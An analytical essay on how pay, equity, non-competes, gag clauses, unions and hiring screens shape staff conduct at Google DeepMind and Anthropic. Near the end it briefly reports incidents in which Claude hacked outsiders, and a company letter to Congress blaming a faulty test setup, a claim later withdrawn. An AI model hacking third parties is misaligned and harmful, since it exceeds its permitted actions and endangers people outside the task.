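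Unvested shares can also keep people quiet. If the engineer in the example thought a release was unsafe, they would lose $5 million by resigning, or by complaining publicly if the lab dismissed them for it. The lab's retention rate could therefore be the same whether its staff were content or frightened. The effect reverses once the shares have vested and the employee can sell them. Someone with several million dollars in the bank can risk losing their job by saying what they think, so labs that want honest criticism have a reason to let staff sell regularly.

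In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who were finishing their postdoctoral training and had several job offers, and compared the offers each person received. Some employers would let them publish and take part in the wider scientific community, while others wanted them to concentrate on the company's products. Comparing salaries between people would have been misleading, because the best scientists tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom. Among offers to the same person, the jobs with more scientific freedom generally paid less, so a biologist who took one gave up income to do science.

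Frontier lab staff seldom have to choose between money and interesting work. An engineer who left an established technology company for a lab in 2023 could get more interesting work, better access to large models and, as it turned out, far more money. Because the lab job was better in almost every respect, the engineer's decision to take it reveals very little about which of these advantages mattered.

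Turning down Meta was often less of a sacrifice than it looked. Anthropic was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion when Amodei praised his staff for refusing, and a year later investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Over that year, $20 million of its shares would have grown to almost $120 million on paper, ignoring dilution. Employees who refused out of conviction ended up as rich as those who refused because they correctly expected the shares to rise, so Jacob Coxon's resignation, two months before his first Anthropic shares vested, is better evidence of conviction than any of their refusals.

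## Google DeepMind: a research lab inside a large technology company

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the aim of building AGI. Google bought it in 2014, and from then on it could not offer researchers shares in a fast-growing start-up. It offered them the freedom to do long-term science and publish it, much like the freedom that the biologists in Scott Stern's study gave up salary for. Since the sale, DeepMind has become steadily more like the rest of Google, and its staff have responded both by leaving and by speaking up.

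### What the founders asked for in 2014

Google reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind. The founders also asked Google to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board to oversee how Google used it. Google agreed, but it never published the terms or named the board's members.

The board reportedly met once, in 2015, and then lapsed. The founders negotiated for several more years for a separate legal structure of the kind non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that May. Suleyman, who often spoke publicly about ethical guardrails, had left DeepMind by then. Fortune (2019) reported that the lab had put him on leave after controversy over some of his projects, though a spokeswoman said only that he was taking time out after "10 hectic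 years".

The founders' bargaining power was greatest just before they signed. Afterwards they could threaten to resign, but no outsider could enforce Google's promises or even check whether it was keeping them. Nobody at DeepMind could overrule Google, whereas OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss their chief executive in 2023.

### The merger with Google Brain

Google had a second AI research group, Google Brain, based mainly in California. Researchers there helped invent the transformer, the design behind almost all modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI built ChatGPT on that design. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged Brain with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

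The merger changed many researchers' daily work. DeepMind had made its name with projects such as AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. After the merger, the priority was Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer as saying that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

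Publishing also became harder. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it particularly hard to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

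Google has an obvious reason to keep valuable techniques secret, since a competitor built a hugely successful product on Google's transformer paper. Withholding research on product weaknesses is harder to defend, because outsiders rely on such papers to learn about hazards. The restrictions also removed one of DeepMind's best ways to compete with rivals' job offers, because scientists who had accepted less money in return for the freedom to publish had less reason to keep accepting it.

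Control has also moved towards California. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved from London to Google's headquarters the year before, took over and reports directly to Sundar Pichai. Insider.gr's *Google*, relaying the Financial Times, described the change as an attempt to turn a culture of scientific research into a business built on AI products.

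### Garden leave and non-competes in London

A DeepMind researcher in London who wants to join a rival may have to wait months to start. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some people who worked on Gemini faced a six-month wait. Some senior researchers faced a year of paid garden leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025).

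Employers can impose the wait in two ways. On garden leave, a researcher who has resigned remains employed and paid during the notice period, but does no work and can't start another job. A non-compete takes effect after employment ends. Workers in the UK are usually unpaid while it lasts, as The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026) explained.

English courts will enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) notes that the law sets no maximum length and doesn't require employers to pay people during the restriction. It also explains that a promise of confidentiality may not be enough, because sensitive knowledge can be hard to separate from experience. A researcher who knows which expensive training methods failed at one lab,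 for example, can hardly ignore that when choosing what to try at another.

DeepMind staff in California don't face long non-competes or notice periods, because the state voids almost all non-competes and at-will employment normally comes without a long notice period. DeepMind's London terms seem less unusual when compared with those of the city's hedge funds, where portfolio managers often have to wait 18 months to two years before joining a competitor and analysts may wait a year.

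Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X in 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. He urged people not to sign such contracts. Microsoft was recruiting from DeepMind, so he had an interest in the matter, but the complaint is reasonable because AI skills go out of date quickly and some employers won't hold a job open for a year. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

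The rules may soon change. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, promised on 9 October 2026 to restrict non-competes, and the government confirmed the plan in its November Budget. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) found almost no detail in the announcement. Ministers have promised a fuller position in early 2027 and may also look at garden leave. The competition regulator favoured banning non-competes below a salary threshold and limiting their length above it (CMA, 2026). Most DeepMind researchers would presumably earn too much to benefit from the ban. If the new law did not cover garden leave, employers could use longer notice periods to get much the same effect as a non-compete.

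### What a long wait does to protest

Someone who resigns on principle and leaves the industry loses little from a temporary ban on joining a competitor, but the ban matters more to a researcher who wants to take their work to a lab they trust. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI. A year of garden leave would have kept him away from safety research for that time.

The wait of up to a year before DeepMind's London staff can work for a rival also weakens any threat to leave together. OpenAI's staff forced their board to back down in November 2023 partly because Microsoft could have put them to work within days. If DeepMind's London staff made the same threat, Google could use the waiting period to replace them or win them back.

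Garden leave can also delay warnings. People on leave are still employees, bound by duties of loyalty and confidentiality, and what they know about the lab's models will be out of date by the time they are free to talk.

Hirschman thought that easy exit drains an organisation of its best critics. If so, a lab that makes leaving harder should keep more of them, and they should complain more. Staff at DeepMind's London office are trying to form a union, which fits this prediction. But British law also gives unions a formal route to recognition, and the organisers say they are acting because of military work, so the difficulty of leaving may not be the cause.

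### From a letter to a union

About 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 asking the lab to end its work with military organisations. Time magazine revealed the letter that August. The signatories were worried about Google's cloud business, which sold DeepMind's technology to outside customers. One of its contracts was Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government. They wanted leaders to investigate whether armed forces were using DeepMind's models, cut off any that were, and create a body to prevent future military use. Google replied that Nimbus was not aimed at sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. Signatories told Time they had received no meaningful response.

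In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build weapons, which it had made after the Project Maven protests. Hassabis, who in 2014 had sought the ban on military use, explained the new AI principles in a blog post with James Manyika, a Google executive. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition, and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Staff have much less to hold the company to than when they could say that a project broke the old list of prohibited uses, because the company now has to judge whether its own oversight is appropriate.

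The Pentagon deal of April 2026 went further, permitting any lawful use of Google's models. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* cites reporting that the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". According to the same reporting, the companies have no right to veto what the government does, so, as with the promises of 2014, the people who care most about the limits cannot enforce them.

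On 5 May 2026 DeepMind staff asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted four things, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of the old promise on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics oversight body
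- a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds

The third is close to what the founders thought they had secured twelve years earlier.

Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* makes clear that the 98% vote in favour took place among people who already belonged to the CWU. The result is therefore very little evidence of support for unionising among other staff, and some headlines were premature in announcing that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise.

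Management has been polite but has conceded little. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* reported that Google said it was "proud" to support national security. A DeepMind employee quoted by Computer Weekly said leaders had repeatedly told staff that customers used their work only for administrative purposes. The employee replied that such uses would still make killing cheaper and more efficient. In May DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks at Acas, the state conciliation service. It told staff that it would treat them the same whether or not they joined a union, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*. DeepMind is also contesting a legal claim by a researcher of Palestinian origin who says it unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its work for Israel.

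The talks failed. On 12 November 2026 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a binding ballot. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that managers had passed the matter to human resources as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith.

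The unions must first satisfy the committee that they have enough support. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected a vote soon and put the number of staff covered at 1,200, compared with about 1,000 in other reports.

Winning the vote would not give the union a say over the Pentagon contract. DeepMind argues that employees can negotiate only about matters such as hours and holidays. This seems broadly right about what the law would compel the company to discuss, since Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also notes that British law limits unions' influence to things like working conditions. The right to refuse a project might be the easiest demand to present as a working condition. To win their other demands, staff would have to rely on being hard to replace. Some have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to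 improve products such as Gemini. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the union, heard from employees that DeepMind worries about attrition and has not made layoffs in years.

### Two resignations and a lifetime ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI that would route electricity more efficiently. She called it "a dream company". She resigned in October 2026 because of Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal in April, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her letter to colleagues, in which she wrote that she no longer believed their technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

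Liguori tried to change DeepMind through the union campaign before she resigned. She left over what customers could do with AI now, whereas Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over what it might do in the future. Governments can act on her concern without accepting any theory about superintelligence, but they cannot learn from it whether DeepMind tests its models properly.

She also told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over military work, then published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024, the year OpenAI dropped its own lifelong ban on criticism. DeepMind staff signed the clause when they took the job, rather than when they left, as at OpenAI, so they could agree to it without much thought and forget about it. Some UK employees found it in their own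 contracts only after Liguori's interview.

British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting evidence of a crime or a danger to health and safety. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Kirsch's agreement mentioned no such exception. He had complained about this in a formal disclosure in September, without result. Many worries about AI would fall outside the exception. A researcher who thinks the lab is moving too fast may have no evidence of a crime or an immediate danger, only an informed opinion that the clause forbids them to voice.

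Dozens of staff discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, and on 30 October an executive told them that the company would not enforce it against people who had left. Days later, Google said it had removed the restriction on former employees from new contracts. Existing contracts did not change, but Steinhorn reported on 1 December that the company was considering amending them. Staff got most of what they wanted on free speech within a fortnight, after failing for two years to change a military contract. The concession cost Google no revenue, and refusing would have produced more bad publicity.

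### Noam Shazeer and John Jumper

DeepMind's most famous departures of 2026 had no declared connection with military work. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, announced on 17 June that he was joining OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, announced on 19 June that he was joining Anthropic. The announcements were two days apart, not within a day of each other as Nolan reports.

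Neither Shazeer nor Jumper gave a reason for leaving. Shazeer wrote that it had been "a difficult decision to move on" and that he was excited to work with OpenAI's team. Jumper thanked Hassabis, called DeepMind "a special place" and said he would take some time to recharge, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*.

Gil Luria, a financial analyst, told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic could attract researchers by promising less bureaucracy and more focus on superintelligence. Former employees said that Google's researchers had to navigate internal politics to get computing power, according to *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* in Hindustan Times. Both rivals were also preparing to go public, which made their equity attractive.

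Shazeer's history gives the complaint about bureaucracy some support. He left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI after Google was slow to release chatbots. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal reported at $2.7 billion, and he stayed for less than two years. He seems to have wanted Google to move faster, so his departure was probably not a protest against commercial pressure.

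Jumper's case looks more like one. He had moved from science to Google's effort to build AI coding tools, an area where Google trailed its competitors. A Nobel-winning chemist might well resent that, but he then chose Anthropic, whose main products include coding tools, and he has not said what he will do there.

### Zeki's arrivals and departures

The data company Zeki tried to determine whether such departures were part of a trend, using public information on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Its main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people hired in a period divided by the number who left. Nolan reports that DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12:1 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2:1 in the third quarter of 2026. For 2025, Zeki put the ratio at 3:1 for Meta, 5.7:1 for OpenAI and 22:1 for Anthropic.

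It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic's staff are eleven times as loyal as DeepMind's, but the ratio depends heavily on growth. Here are two invented firms that each lose 10% of their staff in a year:

| | Staff at start | Leave | Join | Staff at end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm that doubles | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11:1 |
| Large firm that grows by a tenth | 6,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 6,600 | 2:1 |

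Employees are equally likely to leave either firm. A growing company has to replace everyone who leaves and also hire extra people, so its ratio of hires to departures equals one plus the growth rate divided by the departure rate.

Zeki also found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 27% at DeepMind since 2022. At Anthropic's growth rate, a ratio of 22:1 implies that about 7% of its researchers and engineers leave each year. A lab that lost 7% a year but grew only as fast as DeepMind would have a ratio of a little under 5:1, so growth explains most of the gap between 22:1 and 2:1. This is only a rough estimate, because the periods don't match exactly, but the rest of the gap suggests that DeepMind loses people faster than Anthropic or that DeepMind's growth has recently slowed.

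The fall in DeepMind's own ratio is just as hard to interpret, because slower growth alone could cause it. A company that lost 5% of its staff every year would drop from 12:1 to 2:1 if its growth slowed from 55% to 5%. Google also merged Brain into DeepMind in the quarter the starting figure comes from, so that figure is too high if Zeki counted any of Brain's researchers as arrivals.

Two of Zeki's other findings sound worse than they are. It reported a "net loss" in language models and related systems because specialists in them made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and only 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 people named on the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, the version that solved protein structures, had left. If 9% of a group leave each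 year, the rate SignalFire gave for engineers at the largest technology companies, about 11 of the 29 would have left by now.

Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, which was much larger than Anthropic, and 14% to OpenAI. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind accounted for 49% of the researchers and engineers hired in 2022–23 but only 18.6% of those hired in 2025–26, as competitors recruited more heavily there. Scientists in London who want to work at a frontier lab now have several alternatives to DeepMind, whereas they once had few.

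## Anthropic: hiring for mission, from start-up to public company

Anthropic screens recruits for commitment to its mission as well as ability, and it checks that commitment more thoroughly than its competitors do. It has continued to do this while growing from seven founders to about 5,300 employees and going public in November 2026. It recently hired about a quarter of the researchers and engineers leaving DeepMind.

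### The founders and their argument

Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. The founders also left because of personal wounds and struggles over power and credit, according to *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

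Most of the first employees came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. Its members came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. More than half of the founding team lived at some point in a San Francisco group house that the Amodeis shared with Holden Karnofsky, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), a summary of another Wall Street Journal report. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and later married Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic. Both siblings now reject the label "effective altruist", which Dario Amodei did after the movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison.

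In 2023, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and former physics professor, gave Vox a scientific reason for people who fear AI to build it. He argued that safety researchers have to run experiments on the most advanced models, which only well-funded companies have. He said 15 years as a theoretical physicist had taught him that theorists "have no clue what's going on" without some contact with the thing they study.

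Dario Amodei adds a commercial reason, which he calls the "race to the top". He argues that a careful and successful company shows its competitors that they can be careful and still succeed, and that customers, recruits and governments then expect caution from every company. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that this works far better when the careful company is at the frontier.

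Amodei also gives recruits a part in this plan by asking those who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After about five such cases, he says, the other company gets sick of it and often sets up a team to do the same thing (Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies*). This is a clever use of scarce talent, but it works only if people join for the practice, because recruits who come for the shares can only tell competitors to pay more.

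The weakness of the founders' argument is that it sets no limit on which precautions the company could give up to stay ahead. If influence comes from being at the front, any precaution that makes the company lose its lead also reduces its influence, so even the most safety-minded employee has a reason to oppose it.

The founders tried to build an outside check by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and would eventually elect most of its directors. They wanted people with nothing to gain financially to be able to stop the company if it became dangerous. But Vox noted that the first five trustees seemed to come disproportionately from the effective altruism movement. One ran a foundation that supported effective altruist projects, and another had been managing director of GiveWell. So although the trustees had no financial stake, they probably shared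 many of the founders' assumptions.

### Rice and beans

The journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in the spring of 2023, when about 150 people worked in a cramped office with no security at the door. In his notes, read out on NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026), Roose called it "the most worried company I have covered". The business team was one man and perhaps one colleague. The man told Roose they had to make money so the researchers could "save the world".

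Ivan Vendrov, who had a junior job there at about the same time, remembers the managers surprising everyone with a sushi chef one evening. The next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that it had set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Vendrov resigned in April 2023 after about eight months, before any of his shares vested. A friend was impressed by the sacrifice, but Vendrov said he had not thought about the shares at all (NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*), which would be rare among Anthropic employees in 2026. He wrote from memory and warned readers not to judge the whole company by his experience.

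### From application to interview

Anthropic recruits from a wider range of backgrounds than its reputation suggests. The company says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half its technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning and about half have doctorates. It tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or contributions to free software at the top of their CVs.

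Anthropic interviews candidates by video. Technical candidates write code while the interviewer watches, and they may look things up. The interviewer also asks about their experience and what motivates them. Candidates for other jobs discuss how they think through problems and what draws them to the work. Anthropic gives unsuccessful candidates no feedback and normally asks them to wait a year before reapplying.

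Every candidate also has a culture interview. At most companies, according to researchers who spoke to The Information, the equivalent is a quick check that the candidate has basic social skills and can work with others. Anthropic's interview counts for more and focuses on ethics. Candidates for administrative and policy jobs have it too, according to Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese summary of a Washington Post investigation. One applicant had to read Amodei's essays on good and bad futures with AI before the interview.

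An employee nominated by colleagues conducts the culture interview, Axios reported in August 2026. The interviewer asks about a moral quandary the candidate has faced and how they handled it. One applicant also recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero as a result.

Other applicants remember only a general question about safety measures that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the accounts differ because Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them.

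People also disagree about when Anthropic began asking the question about worthless shares. Two former employees told Axios that it was not part of the process in their time, while posts on Blind, a website where workers write anonymously about their employers, suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one". These accounts could all be right, because Amodei was describing the interview and the others were describing one question in it. If so, Anthropic added the question at roughly the time its shares became extremely valuable.

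One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly answered no, they would not be happy, because they wanted to do good while building a business that could last. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". It seems reasonable, since even Joe Carlsmith wanted his shares partly for security and his family. An interviewer who rejects everyone who admits to mixed feelings will turn away some honest people and hire some who hide theirs.

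### Fixed offers and rehearsed answers

Candidates who pass get an offer they can't negotiate. Amodei defended this when Meta was bidding for his staff. He said that someone whose name Mark Zuckerberg happens to hit with a dart does not deserve ten times the pay of an equally skilled colleague (TechRepublic). The rule also helps with screening, because people who enjoy haggling over pay, or are good at it, gain nothing from it at Anthropic.

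But fixed pay can still be very high. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. Shares come on top of that. When Axios reported Amodei's worry about people joining for the money, the engineer and writer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab (The Next Web). The rule makes pay fair between colleagues, but it doesn't deter people who want to be rich.

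Some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, including mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. Aline Lerner, who founded a firm that sells interview preparation, said this makes sense if it raises your salary by $200,000.

Coaching for a test of sincerity mostly teaches candidates what sincere people say, whereas coaching for a programming test may at least improve their programming. Once the question about shares falling to zero had appeared in the press, every serious applicant could work out the preferred answer, and could give it without losing any money because the question was hypothetical.

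The applicants have changed as well, and this may matter more than coaching. Suppose an interviewer passes 90% of people who care mainly about the mission and 30% of people who care mainly about the money, and that coaching doubles the second figure to 60%. For every 100 applicants:

| Invented case | Mission-minded applicants | Money-minded applicants | Mission-minded hires | Money-minded hires | Mission-minded share of hires |
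|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, obscure lab | 80 | 20 | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Rich, famous lab | 20 | 80 | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| Rich, famous lab, with coaching | 20 | 80 | 18 | 48 | 27% |

The interview is equally strict in the first two cases, yet the mission-minded share of the people hired falls by more than half. Real people have mixed motives and nobody outside Anthropic knows the true rates, but the direction of the change is clear. In 2022 hardly anyone would have joined an obscure safety lab to get rich, so applicants had largely selected themselves for mission. By 2026 Anthropic had to rely on the interview alone to do this.

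Josh Millet, who runs the hiring-test company Criteria, thinks the labs are right to ask about values. He told The State of AI that shared values predict who stays and who speaks up despite the personal risk. But if each interviewer asks a different question and relies on gut feeling, he said, "you've stopped measuring the candidate and started measuring the interviewer". Millet has a commercial interest in this argument, because his company sells standardised tests. A standard question would also be easier to rehearse. Evidence of past behaviour, such as having spent years on safety research when it paid badly or having turned down a better-paid job, is harder to fake.

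### Talks, Slack and donations

Employees' views can change after they join, so hiring for mission is only the first step. Amodei said in February 2026 that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture is good. Every two weeks he speaks to the company for an hour from a three- or four-page document, covering anything from product strategy to geopolitics. Staff call these talks Dario Vision Quests. He also answers questions and shares his thinking in a busy Slack channel (Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*).

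Few heads of large companies tell their staff so much, and an employee who knows the real reasons for a decision is better able to object to it. But an admired founder who talks to staff often also teaches them what to think. Amodei wants a company where "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". Such trust makes cooperation pleasant and quick. It helps less with finding mistakes, because in a good safety culture people check each other's work even when they are sure their colleagues mean well.

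Amodei's openness also depends on staff not repeating what he says outside the company. In March 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over how it could use Claude, someone leaked a memo in which he attacked OpenAI and President Trump. He apologised, saying that it did not reflect his considered views. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, saw little need for the memo, but thought Amodei had adapted quickly to no longer running a research organisation. A former employee told the Washington Post about an earlier leak, of Amodei's views on taking money from the Middle East. Anthropic investigated and dismissed the person it identified as the source, according to Znews. The company declined to comment. Each leak gives a chief executive a reason to be less frank, and leaks become more likely as more people are listening.

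Charitable giving is another part of the culture. The Amodei siblings have each pledged 80% of their founding shares to charity, and each pledge was worth more than $17 billion in the week of the listing. Anthropic matches other employees' donations of shares one for one, up to a quarter of each employee's grant.

Employees who pledge shares to charity also gain votes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the share sale, explains that employees receive special shares that carry votes on certain matters but no claim on profits. They get these almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged. An engineer who has pledged shares can therefore have more say on those matters than a richer colleague who has pledged none.

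Pledges to donate shares are much better evidence of sincerity than interview answers, because they cost employees money. But they don't remove the financial reason to keep going. An employee who has promised most of their shares to a malaria charity will still want the price to rise, and may feel better about wanting it than someone who plans to keep the money, because they can tell themselves that a delay which halves the share price will lead to more deaths.

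### The richest workforce in technology

Anthropic's staff became wealthy in stages. In May 2025 the company offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million per person, at a valuation of $61.5 billion (The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) put its market value after the first day at $1.75 trillion.

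Fore reported that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price of $83. An estimated 598 employees, about one in nine, held more than $100 million each, not counting the founders. Stakes differed widely between people who arrived in 2022 and those who arrived last summer. Even so, The Week's *Anthropic* says that nearly all of the 5,300 employees are now millionaires.

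Anthropic's prospectus reports a "regrettable attrition" rate of 1% for the year to September 2026, which the company credits to its culture. If it had an average of 3,000 employees that year, it lost about 30 people it wanted to keep. The company decides which departures are regrettable, so the figure might exclude a persistent critic. Unvested shares also gave staff a strong reason to stay until the listing. The figure will be more informative a year from now, when many of these employees will have sold enough shares to be financially secure for life.

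Outside shareholders will have trouble forcing Anthropic to put profits first, which is the usual fear when a company lists. The seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most important matters, and the company has warned investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Unlike OpenAI's staff, who had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023, Anthropic's staff have votes, so the people the founders hired could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust.

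Anthropic can also come under financial pressure in other ways. It has agreed to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts. A long pause would leave it paying for chips while its revenue fell behind. Staff who own shares would also lose money, so there would be pressure against a pause even if no outside investor complained. The columnist Parmy Olson, quoted in The Week, compared Anthropic with Facebook, which kept talking about "connecting people" after its 2012 listing while it found harmful new ways to keep them scrolling.

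Anthropic warns in its prospectus that competition, the loss of senior people or very fast growth could cause it to drift from its mission, and so harm the culture it considers essential to its success (Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*).

### The promise to stop training

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. It used to include a promise to stop training once models reached a certain level of capability, unless the company could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company blamed competition and the lack of regulation.

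A decent argument for the change is that if one careful lab stops while the others carry on, less careful people may build equally dangerous models. Amodei has defended the new version on the grounds that it gives the company flexibility. But competitors and weak laws were hardly surprising in 2026. A promise to stop is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and Anthropic dropped its promise as it was becoming clear how much it would lose.

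Withdrawing the written commitment to halt training also fits poorly with Anthropic's culture interview, in which it was asking applicants at the time whether they could accept the company giving up AI for the sake of safety.

Anthropic can still slow down even though it has not promised to. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. He has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but by the end of November it had delayed training its next frontier model and moved many researchers from capabilities to safety, a greater sacrifice than most companies would accept.

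Stopping a training run, though, is now a voluntary decision rather than a rule. An Anthropic researcher who thinks a run should stop has to persuade colleagues each time, and those colleagues can point to what competitors are doing.

### Former allies turn against the company

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement headed "MisAnthropic", which said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included two Nobel laureates, the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl (Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*). The signatories accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments. They especially objected to its work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help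 to build better AI systems. The alliance was odd because some of its members want AI to advance faster. One signatory, Igor Babuschkin, had co-founded the rival lab xAI.

More than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters the next day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His account is secondhand, but five years earlier such people would have been recommending Anthropic to each other.

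Amodei had answered a similar attack in October. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things he thought a safety-minded company would not have done. Amodei called four of them ordinary business, including huge purchases of computing power and heavy spending on automating AI research, and defended two others, both changes to safety policy. He accepted that the company could have handled the other three better. One was a letter in which the company told Congress that incidents where Claude hacked outsiders came from a faulty test setup rather than misaligned goals. The company later withdrew that claim.

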